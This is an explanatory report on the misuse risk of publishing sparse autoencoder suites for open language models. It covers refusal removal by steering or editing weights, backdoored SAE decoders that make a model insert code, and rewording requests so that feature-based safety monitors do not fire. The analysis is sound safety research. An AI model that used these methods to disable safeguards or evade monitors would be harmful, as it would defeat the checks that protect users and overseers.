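# Published sparse autoencoder suites for open models as evidence about the risk of releasing interpretability artifacts

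## What a suite contains and how it could do harm

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It breaks that activity into parts called features, which people can often name, such as French, legal language, or a request that the model is about to refuse. Since 2024, Google DeepMind, a team at Fudan University, the company Goodfire and Alibaba's Qwen team have published SAEs for the open models Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A model is open if anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A suite is a published set of SAEs that covers many or all of a model's layers.

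Researchers use suites to work out why a model answers as it does. The same files can help someone find and change the feature behind a behaviour, even when that behaviour is a safeguard. How much harm publication makes possible depends on what the files contain, what else a person needs to use them, and what that person could have done without them.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

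A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers: 26 in the smallest Gemma 2 model, 64 in Qwen's 27-billion-parameter models. Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's list separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps in roughly this form:

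x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers rather than replacing the list. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and they picture the sublayers as reading from it and writing to it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text.

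Each number in an activation means little on its own, because it takes part in many unrelated concepts. SAEs are based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to the stream in varying amounts. Any one text involves few concepts. The announcement of the first large suite, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the example of a model writing about omelettes, which will use the concept of eggs but probably not that of relativity. If this picture is right, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and a suitable network could learn that set.

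### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE does its work in two steps:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The encoder W_enc has one row for each feature, and multiplying a row by x gives that feature's score, which the bias b_enc shifts up or down. The function σ then sets most scores to zero. JumpReLU zeroes any score below a threshold learned for that feature, while TopK keeps only the k highest scores. The result, f(x), contains the strength of each active feature and zeros for the rest. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one feature's direction. The SAE multiplies each direction by its feature's value in f(x), then adds the results and a second bias, b_dec, to get x̂, its approximation of x.

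In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) train each SAE to minimise the squared distance between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty for every active feature. The SAE therefore learns to reconstruct the activation accurately from few directions. The researchers don't specify in advance which features it should learn.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, x = (3, 4, 2.2), and the dictionary has four features. For simplicity, assume each encoder row equals its feature's direction, the decoder bias is zero, and the encoder biases are zero except for −0.2 on feature 3.

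| Feature | Direction | Score | Threshold | Value in f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.2 − 0.2 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 | 1 | 5 |

Two features remain, so the rebuilt activation is 2 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 2). The SAE misses (0, 0, 0.2), which is the reconstruction error.

In a real model, this error can greatly reduce performance. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) replaced activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an SAE's reconstructions while the model wrote answers to short programming problems. The model alone solved 67.6% of the problems. With an untampered SAE, the median across layers was 20.1%. That SAE came from the base version of the model, before its training as an assistant, which may account for some of the loss.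 Still, an SAE's features only approximate what goes on inside a model, sometimes poorly.

### Transcoders and skip connections

An SAE lists the features present in a given activation. A transcoder approximates the computation of an MLP sublayer by predicting the sublayer's output from its input, again using a few active features. The equations have the same form as before, but training compares the result with MLP(x) instead of x.

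With an SAE on either side of an MLP sublayer, a researcher can see which features went in and which came out for a particular text, but not the general rule that connects them. Transcoders expose more of the rule. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one, at the same token, is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. Only the activation depends on the text. In the small model GPT-2, they multiplied one feature's encoder direction by the model's table of token embeddings, without running any text, and the highest-scoring tokens were pieces of surnames, such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

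Some of what an MLP does is plain linear arithmetic, such as rotating or rescaling its input. A skip connection gives the transcoder a separate term for that part:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The features can then specialise in what the linear term cannot express. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found that transcoders with the extra term imitated the MLP more accurately for a given number of active features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reported this gain without lowering the features' interpretability scores. A cross-layer transcoder extends the method to the MLP sublayers of several layers together.

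### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs:

h' = h + αd

Here h is an activation, d is a direction, and α sets how much of the direction to add. A negative α subtracts it.

Suppose that feature 3 in the toy dictionary fires on requests the model refuses. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* gives one way to switch it off, which is to set the feature to zero, decode again, and add back the error so that nothing else changes. The result is (3, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 0.2) = (3, 4, 0.2). Direct steering with d = (0, 0, 1) and α = −2 gives the same list, (3, 4, 2.2) − (0, 0, 2) = (3, 4, 0.2), so the encoder is unnecessary for this purpose. The steering code in Stanford NLP's *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope* only multiplies one decoder direction by a chosen size and adds it to the activation. Someone who wants to steer therefore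 needs just one list of numbers from a suite of many gigabytes, and that list is small enough to email.

That person also needs access to h, because steering adds αd to it in the middle of the model's computation. This requires a copy of the model on one's own machine or a service that lets customers adjust the model's activations. Someone who can only type into a chat window cannot add αd.

Goodfire found some features easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, but preventing one often took several, perhaps because the dictionary held near-duplicates or because later layers restored what the change had removed. Switching off refusals means preventing a behaviour, so this finding suggests that it would often take several features too.

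### What a download holds

A Gemma Scope SAE consists of an encoder, a decoder, two biases and a list of thresholds. *SAE Res Qwen3.5 27B W80K L0 50*, the model card for one of Qwen's releases, lists four arrays per layer and no thresholds, because the SAEs use the TopK rule with 50 active features. Each activation has 5,120 numbers and each dictionary has 81,920 features, so the SAEs contain about 839 million numbers per layer and nearly 54 billion across all 64 layers, twice as many as the model has.

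Larger releases offer more variety. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one mid-sized Gemma 3 model, has separate folders for SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output, and for transcoders. Within these folders, the user chooses a layer, a dictionary size from about 16,000 to a million features, and a target for how many features are active at once. Each SAE comes with a small configuration file.

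Most feature labels are found outside the suite itself. An SAE identifies its features by number, so someone has to find out what each one responds to. For its Llama SAE, Goodfire collected examples of text that activated each feature and had Anthropic's model Claude describe what the examples shared. For Gemma, Google sends users to Neuronpedia, a website with searchable pages for individual features. One SAE there, for a single layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model, has 65,536 features. A label is a guess, based on examples, about what activates a feature, and it doesn't describe what happens when someone steers the model with that feature.

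A download also does not include the model, and without the model an SAE cannot answer a question or write a sentence. The download contains neither the model's training text nor the stored activations used to train the SAE. For the first Gemma suite, those activations took up about 20 pebibytes, or some 20 million gigabytes.

### Five routes to harm

The obvious worry is that someone could use a suite to switch off a model's refusals. Developers train their assistants to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. If a feature carries the decision to decline, a person running the model could subtract that feature's direction from the model's activations and ask again. Suite developers have recognized this risk. McDougall and colleagues list both fixing jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and finding new ones among the problems their suite might help with, and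 Goodfire foresaw steering that would "elicit jailbreaks and additional capabilities of models".

Steering ends when the program stops, but a person who holds the weights can make its effect permanent by editing them. If the direction d has length 1, replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − d(dᵀW) leaves the model unable to write anything along d. The editor can then pass the altered model to people who know nothing about SAEs. Besides targeting refusal, an editor might try to plant a false belief or a bias in favour of a product.

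Someone could use a suite to copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs or internal signals of another. A dictionary can identify which signals are worth copying. People already do something similar for ordinary reasons. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* was built to choose features for training a draft model, a small model that predicts a large model's next words so that the large one can run faster. A suite could similarly expose hidden knowledge if someone finds, deliberately or by chance, features tied to something the model learned but was trained not to say.

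A suite can reveal facts about a model's weights even if nobody uses it to steer the model. The shapes of the arrays show the length of the activations, and the number of files may show the number of layers. Transcoders reveal much more. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model with sharply specialised MLP neurons, the single units inside an MLP sublayer, and tested how well a transcoder and an SAE recovered the neurons' weights. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between a neuron's true output direction and its nearest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

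Something similar happens in the published suites. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features that closely match a single neuron on both the input and the output side. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, transcoders with 32,000 features contained a match for 78% of the neurons, and those with 256,000 features for 93%. The matches are approximate, and someone without the weights would not know which features match neurons. They could guess, however, by comparing two transcoders trained from different random starts and keeping the features that appear in both. In the narrowest of these transcoders, 9,800 features reappeared when the training was repeated this way, and 7,600 of them matched neurons. This method matters only for closed models, which are offered through a service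 without their weights, because anyone can already read the weights of an open model.

A tampered SAE can harm the person who downloads it. Ahlers and colleagues altered only the decoder of published SAEs, so the features that fire on a given activation stayed the same while the rebuilt activation changed. When a user inserts such an SAE into an untouched model, the model does what the attacker chose. In their tests, the model added a harmless extra line of code to the programs it wrote, in about nine of ten tasks at the median layer. A cruder attack uses the file format. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), several common ways of saving a model, including PyTorch's torch.save, let an attacker hide commands that run when somebody loads the file. One of the paper's examples deletes everything on the user's machine.

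### Marginal risk

Knowing that a file could help somebody do harm is not enough to tell how much harm its release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) centres the debate over open models on marginal risk, which is the additional risk to society from a release compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another stated reference point. For example, a model that recites facts about a pathogen from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that already exists.

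Under their framework, an analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk and defences that exist without the release, gives evidence of the risk the release adds, judges how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When they checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and there were already victims.

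The paper acknowledges that its marginal-risk framework covers only known risks and cannot be used to weigh them against the benefits of a release. Those benefits are most of the reason for publishing SAEs, so a marginal-risk estimate is only part of the decision.

Someone who has downloaded an open model's weights and wants it to answer a request it refuses can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on chosen examples, without any suite. Kapoor and colleagues note that users of open models can remove safeguards this way. The person can also find a steering direction without an SAE, by comparing the model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. Existing defences are weak because the model's maker cannot see how other people use the model on their own computers and cannot recall copies of the weights.

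The person can also train an SAE. A whole suite takes a lot of computation; Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3, and produced over 400 SAEs in their main release. But someone interested in one behaviour does not need that many. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, made by an outside user, covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. It used 110 million tokens of code per layer, compared with 4 to 16 billion tokens for each Gemma SAE. The resulting dictionary is narrower, but it shows that people who have the weights can train SAEs themselves.

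For this person, a published suite mainly reduces the time and skill needed. Typing "refusal" into a search box is easier than preparing a fine-tuning run, which might matter for people who would otherwise give up. A suite could also add risk if steering with its features left the model more capable than fine-tuning does. Experiments would have to test both possibilities. But even a refusal feature that worked perfectly would add little to what fine-tuning already achieves.

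The comparison gives a different result for the tampered file, where the person with the weights means no harm. Here the baseline is the risk users already run when they download altered models and adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour). Ahlers and colleagues trained adapters to insert the same line of code, and these succeeded in 94% to 100% of test tasks, slightly more often than a typical tampered SAE. Using an SAE therefore gives an attacker little extra power, but it makes the attack harder to notice, because a user who checks the model's own weights will find them unchanged from the maker's release.

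## What the makers released and what they said about misuse

Technical reports, launch posts and model cards (the pages that accompany a download) provide some record of how Google, Goodfire and the Qwen team decided whether their suites were safe to release. These documents are good evidence of what the makers believed and what precautions they took, but weaker evidence of how large the risk is, because a company that wants to publish has a reason to find the risk small.

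### The suites and their licences

In December 2025 Google published Gemma Scope 2, which it believed to be the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. They also trained crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that works on several layers at once. In the launch post, they report storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and training more than a trillion parameters.

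*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a suite of 544 SAEs covering every layer of seven models. The team trained two sets of SAEs for each model, which differ in how many features can be active at once and sometimes in dictionary size.

| Suite | Date | Models | Layers | Files | Licence and stated precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | 2024 | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | All in the 2B and 9B, some in the 27B | SAEs and some transcoders | CC-BY-4.0 |
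| Llama Scope (Fudan University) | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 256 SAEs | Public download |
| Goodfire's Llama SAEs | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 19 of the 8B, layer 50 of the 70B | One SAE per model | Meta's Llama licences; toxic features removed, with access for safety researchers on request |
| Goodfire's DeepSeek SAEs | 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | One | SAEs | Public download |
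| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind) | December 2025 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All | SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders, plus cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba) | 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 544 SAEs | Written ban on misuse |

Only a model trained as an assistant has refusals to switch off, so it matters which version of a model the SAEs were trained on. Goodfire used the assistant versions of Llama. Google used both the assistant versions of Gemma 3 and the base versions, which have not had assistant training. Llama Scope's SAEs were trained on base models, as were all of Qwen-Scope's except those for the 27-billion-parameter model.

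This probably limits misuse less than it might seem to. McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for the assistant versions of Gemma 3 by training the finished base SAEs further on chat data. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had suggested that most features carry over from base to assistant models.

The licences also differ. CC-BY-4.0 lets anyone copy, alter and sell the files if they credit the maker, and it doesn't prohibit any kind of use. Meta's Llama licences include an acceptable use policy. The difference is smaller in practice, because a suite is of little use without its model, and Google prohibits certain uses of Gemma 3 itself.

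Outside users have also published SAEs. DeLeeuw (2026) built *BioRefusalAudit* over a weekend at a hackathon on AI and biology, and published several SAEs for two small Gemma models. The SAEs were trained or fine-tuned for biology, and one used text from a project that measures hazardous knowledge in language models.

### Goodfire's filter

Goodfire took the most active precautions of the companies in the table. In September 2024 it opened a chat tool for Llama 3 8B that let users look up features and turn them up or down. It had already worked with Haize Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, to show how steering could help find them. Before opening the tool, Goodfire filtered out "a significant portion of harmful features", along with example texts and any user inputs or outputs that broke its rules. Safety researchers could write to the company for the removed features.

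McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* describes the same three measures for Ember, the paid service that followed: removing features, filtering user inputs and model outputs, and giving researchers access case by case. The removed features were associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour.

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024), which the company published in December 2024, reports that the filter removed about 30% of the features in the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% in the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, which never fire on any text and which a maker might remove just to tidy up. If dead features made up 28 of the 30 percentage points, only 2% of the dictionary would have been removed as harmful. The percentages are therefore upper limits on the share of features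 removed as harmful, and they cannot show which of the two models had more harmful features.

Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. McGrath and colleagues trace these features to the training text, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and chatbots. Google used prompts from the same dataset for the assistant versions in Gemma Scope 2, so that suite may well contain similar features.

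The published categories describe unpleasant or dangerous subject matter. A feature that fires when the model is about to decline a request doesn't obviously fall under any of them, because declining is the behaviour the developer wants. Goodfire also advertised its SAEs as promising for strengthening safeguards against jailbreaks, which would be hard without the features involved in refusing. So the filter may have removed many features tied to violent or sexual text but left the ones most useful for switching off refusals.

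### From the hosted tool to the downloadable files

A company can inspect the inputs and outputs of a service it runs, but not those of an SAE once it has published the weights. Of Goodfire's three measures, only removing features can still limit what someone who downloads the weights can do.

Goodfire published the SAE weights on 10 January 2025. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives the layers and the number of active features but doesn't mention any filtering. Goodfire states on the model cards for both SAEs that it removed toxic features before release and that safety researchers can ask for them.

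The downloadable files are therefore filtered, but the cards do not show how many features were removed or whether they match those missing from the hosted tool. "Toxic" might also cover less than the categories McGrath lists. Somebody could search the files for missing entries or for directions filled with zeros. Comparing the result with the hosted tool would now require Goodfire's records, because the company announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated the demo and the API through which other programs used the tool.

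The hosted service also had a function called AutoSteer, which the downloadable files lack. Users described a behaviour, and AutoSteer found features that would produce it and set their strengths automatically. Someone with only the downloaded SAE has to do this manually, starting by finding out what each numbered feature means.

The cards originally sent users to Goodfire's own software for labels. Neuronpedia has since made labels easier to find with a public page, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE*, where anyone can browse the larger SAE's features and search their descriptions.

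Public labels would expose any features that Goodfire hid in the hosted tool but left in the file. A new label cannot bring back a feature if Goodfire deleted its direction from the file. Searching the public labels for the subjects on Goodfire's list would be an easy way to find out how thorough the removal was.

Removing a concept's features from an SAE, however thoroughly, leaves the model unchanged, so the model still represents the concept. A determined person with the model's weights can recover the concept's direction by comparing activations, without an SAE. Goodfire's filter mostly deters people who lack the skill or patience to do that.

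Removing features can also make defence harder, because a feature that fires on violent or fraudulent text can help detect it. The Qwen team built a toxicity classifier from features that respond to toxic text. Google's launch post for Gemma Scope 2 used a feature for online scams as an illustration, which activated on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince". Goodfire might have removed a feature like that as malicious behaviour. Offering the missing features on request was a reasonable compromise, although it left the company to judge who counted as a safety researcher.

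### The argument from weak models

One reason McGrath and colleagues gave for publishing was that they did not think SAEs for the leading open models of the time meaningfully affected risks such as biological weapons or mass persuasion, because "the base model does not seem sufficiently capable for that".

The argument depends on the unstated premise that steering adds no knowledge. If an SAE only changes how a model uses what it has already learned, a steered model can do no more damage than it could if it complied with every request. So if a fully compliant model would be of little use to someone making a weapon, a tool that makes the model comply would also be of little use.

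The premise is plausible, and a small demonstration in the same post gives it some support. McGrath and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of about 0.5, the style changed completely. At 0.6, most of the factual claims were still right, though the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1.0 many were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were.

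Strong steering can thus damage the knowledge that someone trying to make a weapon would seek. But this result comes from a single question, and adding a persona is different from removing a refusal, which may need weaker steering. The grading model also gave the last answer a high score because it checked for coherence and pirate speech but not factual accuracy. A test of refusal removal that counts any answer other than a refusal as a success could also miss factual errors and overstate the danger.

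The company based its judgement that the models were too weak on an impression. McGrath and colleagues reported no test of what the models could do for a biologist, with or without steering. They promised to develop safety evaluations as their work grew, and said they would base a Responsible Scaling Plan, a policy that ties precautions to what a model can do, on these evaluations.

The argument also becomes outdated as models improve. Goodfire later published SAEs for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason at length before answering, and we can infer little about that release from a judgement about Llama in 2024. A defence based on marginal risk would be stronger, because the comparison with fine-tuning holds however capable the model is. McGrath and colleagues did not make this defence, though it would also support their decision to publish.

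The makers recognised that harms range in severity from unpleasant text to weapons. One company thought its SAEs were irrelevant to biological weapons but could make a chatbot produce graphic descriptions of crimes, so it filtered the release.

### Qwen-Scope's written ban

The Qwen team's report is franker about misuse than anything Goodfire published, but the team's precaution is weaker. In a short section on social impact, the team acknowledges that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". It urges developers not to use the suite or the Qwen models in ways that violate human ethical values, and then sets rules.

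The rules forbid using interpretability tools "to interfere with model capabilities", except for scientific research. They also forbid producing or spreading harmful information that violates public order, good morals or "socialist core values", such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory or incendiary content. Violators automatically lose their authorisation and bear the legal consequences, and the project owner keeps the right to interpret the rules.

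Taken literally, the first rule would forbid much of what the report encourages. The report's title describes sparse features as development tools, and its experiments include steering models and using features to train them. A company that used these methods to suppress an unwanted habit in its product would break the rule, because it would be changing the model's behaviour for a commercial purpose. The team presumably meant to forbid sabotage or the removal of safeguards, but the wording leaves honest users to guess what is allowed and lets the owner decide.

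Enforcement is harder still, because ending someone's authorisation does not delete their copy of the files. A written ban can deter businesses with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it can give the owner grounds for a complaint when misuse comes to light. But someone who wants a model to write incendiary text in private has little reason to follow it.

The team probably meant it when it called the safeguards for its own release insufficient, since a company gains nothing obvious by saying so. But the sentence is about interpretability research in general, and the team cites no incident or experiment to support it. Safeguards could also be poor without there being much misuse to prevent.

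### Google's permissive release

McDougall and colleagues list finding new jailbreaks as a practical application, right after fixing jailbreaks. Looking for weaknesses before attackers find them is ordinary security practice, and the researchers evidently saw finding jailbreaks as part of defending against them.

The technical paper does not discuss other possible consequences of making jailbreaks easier to find. Its two appendices cover how often features fire and how to train large SAEs efficiently. On the model card for the 4-billion-parameter assistant, McDougall and colleagues explain what each folder contains and recommend a dictionary size. In the launch post, they list refusal mechanisms among the behaviours outsiders can now study, and hope for better defences against jailbreaks. None of these documents assesses how someone might misuse the suite.

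Google may have reviewed the release internally, but if it did, outsiders can't check its reasoning from the published documents. The documents contain no warning about misuse, which suggests that the team thought the risk was small or already covered by whatever Google decided when it released Gemma 3. Either belief would be understandable, because anyone who can download the suite can also download the model, and Google had already made the more consequential decision when it released the model.

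McGrath and colleagues at Goodfire found that steering worked better with SAEs from around the middle of the model that had smaller dictionaries and fewer active features. They expected larger dictionaries from early or late layers to be better for recognising what a text is about. This suggests that a cautious maker could in principle publish the SAEs that are best for detection and keep back those best for steering, an option the makers do not discuss. Google publishes a range of dictionary sizes for every layer, so its suite serves both uses.

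### What researchers wrote about their own SAEs in 2026

Researchers who publish SAEs with a paper often have to address misuse, if only briefly. One common checklist includes a question about the safeguards authors have put in place for data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors who think the question doesn't apply can answer "N/A" with a sentence of explanation.

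Several papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comment on the risk of misuse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests SAEs against random baselines, says the released SAEs and code "pose no meaningful misuse risk". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) says only, "Our model is not high risk of misuse." *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives slightly more explanation, saying that its SAEs are for small and medium-sized models and have "no demonstrated dual-use risk". A dual-use tool is one that can serve both good and harmful ends.

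The last answer is also the most careful, because a risk can go undemonstrated when nobody has looked for it. The other two call the risk absent or low without giving reasons. They may well be right, but authors will mostly give first impressions on a form that accepts one sentence, and ticking "N/A" takes less writing than raising a concern.

Papers about steering tend to express more concern about misuse. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) presents directions that make a model safer and more resistant to a jailbreak prompt, but warns that reversing a direction may make the model less safe. This requires changing only the sign of α in the steering formula, so anyone who publishes a good safety direction has probably also published a way to attack the safeguard.

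The reversed direction may not work as well, since preventing a behaviour often takes more features than strengthening it. The researchers recommend checking the model's output before it reaches the user. That protects a company's product, but someone running an open model at home can skip the check.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a method for generating descriptions of SAE features. Its ethics statement says that better access to the features' meanings could help people audit models and manipulate them more precisely.

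*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, adds a risk for people who run models for others. If a monitor raises an alarm when safety-related features activate, and those features are public, an attacker can write requests that do not activate them. With an open model and its suite, the attacker could privately reword a request until it no longer triggers the alarm, then send it to a service that uses the same model and features.

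Fine-tuning a private copy of the model would not help an attacker here, because the target is somebody else's system. The published suite could therefore add more risk for this attack than for refusal removal, at least where an operator uses its features unchanged. The operator could reduce that risk by training a private SAE for the monitor, although an attacker with the model's weights might still find wordings that evade both SAEs.

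The survey recommends that researchers weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour and work with developers to fix a deployed model's weaknesses before describing them in public. It does not call for limits on interpretability research itself, and treats misuse as a problem of how people deploy and evaluate the results.

Where authors took precautions, they mostly restricted harmful text and left the means of producing it available. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026), the researchers planned to withhold the unsafe answers their steered models had written, but to publish the scores for each test question, the steering scripts, the settings and the exact versions of the models and SAEs. Withholding the answers keeps them out of search results and training data, but a reader with the right hardware and a set of harmful requests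 could still produce similar ones. *REINS* (2026), on steering models towards refusal, comes with a set of harmful requests placed in plausible contexts, and relies on usage guidance and licence information as precautions.

DeLeeuw's project, one of the smallest, took the most elaborate precautions. Its tool compares a model's visible answer with its internal features to judge how deep a refusal goes. An attacker could use the tool's scores as feedback when searching for wordings that get past the safeguard. DeLeeuw required a signed declaration for access to the riskiest test prompts and chose the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights, in a version that also forbids use in weapons systems. DeLeeuw argues that permissive licences such as MIT and Apache place no enforceable duty on people who later adapt the work.

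That licence, unlike Google's, gives an injured party grounds to sue, but someone still has to identify the user and bring a case. DeLeeuw also published the biology SAEs openly, and recommended telling the developer first if anyone finds a feature that can be suppressed to disable a model's refusals.

The confident checklist answers and the warnings about reversed directions conflict less than they appear to. A reversed direction could work and still add little marginal risk, or it could fail or leave the model too damaged to be useful. Finding out requires steering a model with a published feature, giving it harmful requests, and comparing its answers with those of a fine-tuned copy and of the same model steered in a random direction.

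## Experiments on switching off refusals

Fine-tuning and steering without an SAE can already weaken an open model's refusals, and they take fewer resources. An experiment is therefore evidence about the risk of publishing a suite only if it shows whether the SAE worked better than these methods. Most researchers who have steered refusals with SAEs were studying other questions, but their controls allow part of the comparison.

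### Harmless features and random directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone steering a model for an innocent purpose could break its safeguards by accident. They applied random steering directions to open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features sampled from Goodfire's SAE.

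The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged the answers. It marked an answer unsafe only if it contained harmful material that addressed the request, and it marked incoherent or repetitive text safe whatever it mentioned. People checked 100 of the answers marked unsafe and agreed with the judge on 94. They did not check for harmful answers that the judge had missed, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

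In *The Rogue Scalpel*, random steering raised the models' compliance rate from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. The paper's revised abstract describes the harmful potential of SAE features as "comparable" to that of random steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, random steering and SAE steering both reached a compliance rate of 4.6% across the 100 requests.

The first version of the paper reported higher figures, 2% to 27% for random directions and 2 to 4 percentage points more for SAE features. That gap came from a test with a single harmful request, though both kinds of direction were applied at the same layer and strength. The 4.6% tie comes from all 100 requests, but the two kinds were applied at different layers, and random directions worked best around the middle of a model. The second version's conclusion still puts SAE features 1 to 4 points ahead. Together, the tests suggest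 that an SAE feature picked without regard to refusal adds between zero and a few percentage points over a random direction.

Counting directions instead of answers gives a similar result. Of the 1,000 random directions, 387 produced a harmful answer to at least five of the 100 requests, compared with 353 of the 1,000 SAE features. The most effective SAE feature worked on 35 requests, and features that worked on one category of request often failed on others.

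A filter like Goodfire's, which removed features by subject, would have missed the most effective features in the experiment because they represented harmless concepts. Developers could not easily find these features by testing either, because a feature that looked safe on one set of requests might prove unsafe on another.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the 30 most effective features with a direction known to control refusal. The average cosine similarity was only 0.027, so these features probably did not work by subtracting the refusal direction. The researchers suggest the steering interfered with the model's computation in some more complicated way. If so, the labels on the features had little to do with the effect, which would explain why random directions did about as well.

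The paper's strongest attack used a single direction built from random ones, without an SAE. On requests not used to build that direction, compliance was about four times as high as under ordinary random steering. Compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3-7B and reached 50.4% on Llama 3.1 70B.

A separate demonstration used Goodfire's hosted service to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a feature for a harmless marketing concept. The model wrote a scam email and other harmful texts, often after adding a disclaimer or presenting them as fiction. Goodfire had said that its paid service filtered inputs and outputs, but the filters evidently did not stop these requests.

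Steering matters more in a hosted service than on a private computer, because the customer may be unable to fine-tune the model. But since random directions worked about as well in the other tests, most of the danger probably came from letting customers change the model's activations at all, and publishing the SAE does not give anyone that access.

### Three controls that measure different things

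In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a control result that seems far more alarming. They trained SAEs for the assistant versions of three small Qwen3 models, then steered two of the models towards refusal with a chosen feature. As a control, they steered with a feature picked at random from the same SAE.

One test used XSTest, a set of harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that sound similar. Without steering, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 68.5% of the harmful requests. Steering with the chosen feature raised this to 95%, while steering with the random feature cut it to 2.3%. A quick reading of these results would suggest that almost any feature will switch refusals off almost completely.

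The way the researchers counted refusals explains this result. They searched each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and treated any answer without one as a non-refusal. If a model breaks down and produces gibberish, its answers lack these phrases and so also count as non-refusals. He et al. conclude that the random feature disrupted the model indiscriminately.

If a steered model responded to 100 harmful requests with 5 usable harmful answers, 5 refusals and 90 passages of gibberish, Korznikov's judge would give a compliance rate of 5%. A search for stock refusal phrases would give a refusal rate of 5%, which could be misread as 95% compliance.

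The control was a random feature from the same dictionary as the chosen one, so the comparison shows that the choice of feature matters, but it cannot show whether someone without the dictionary would have done worse.

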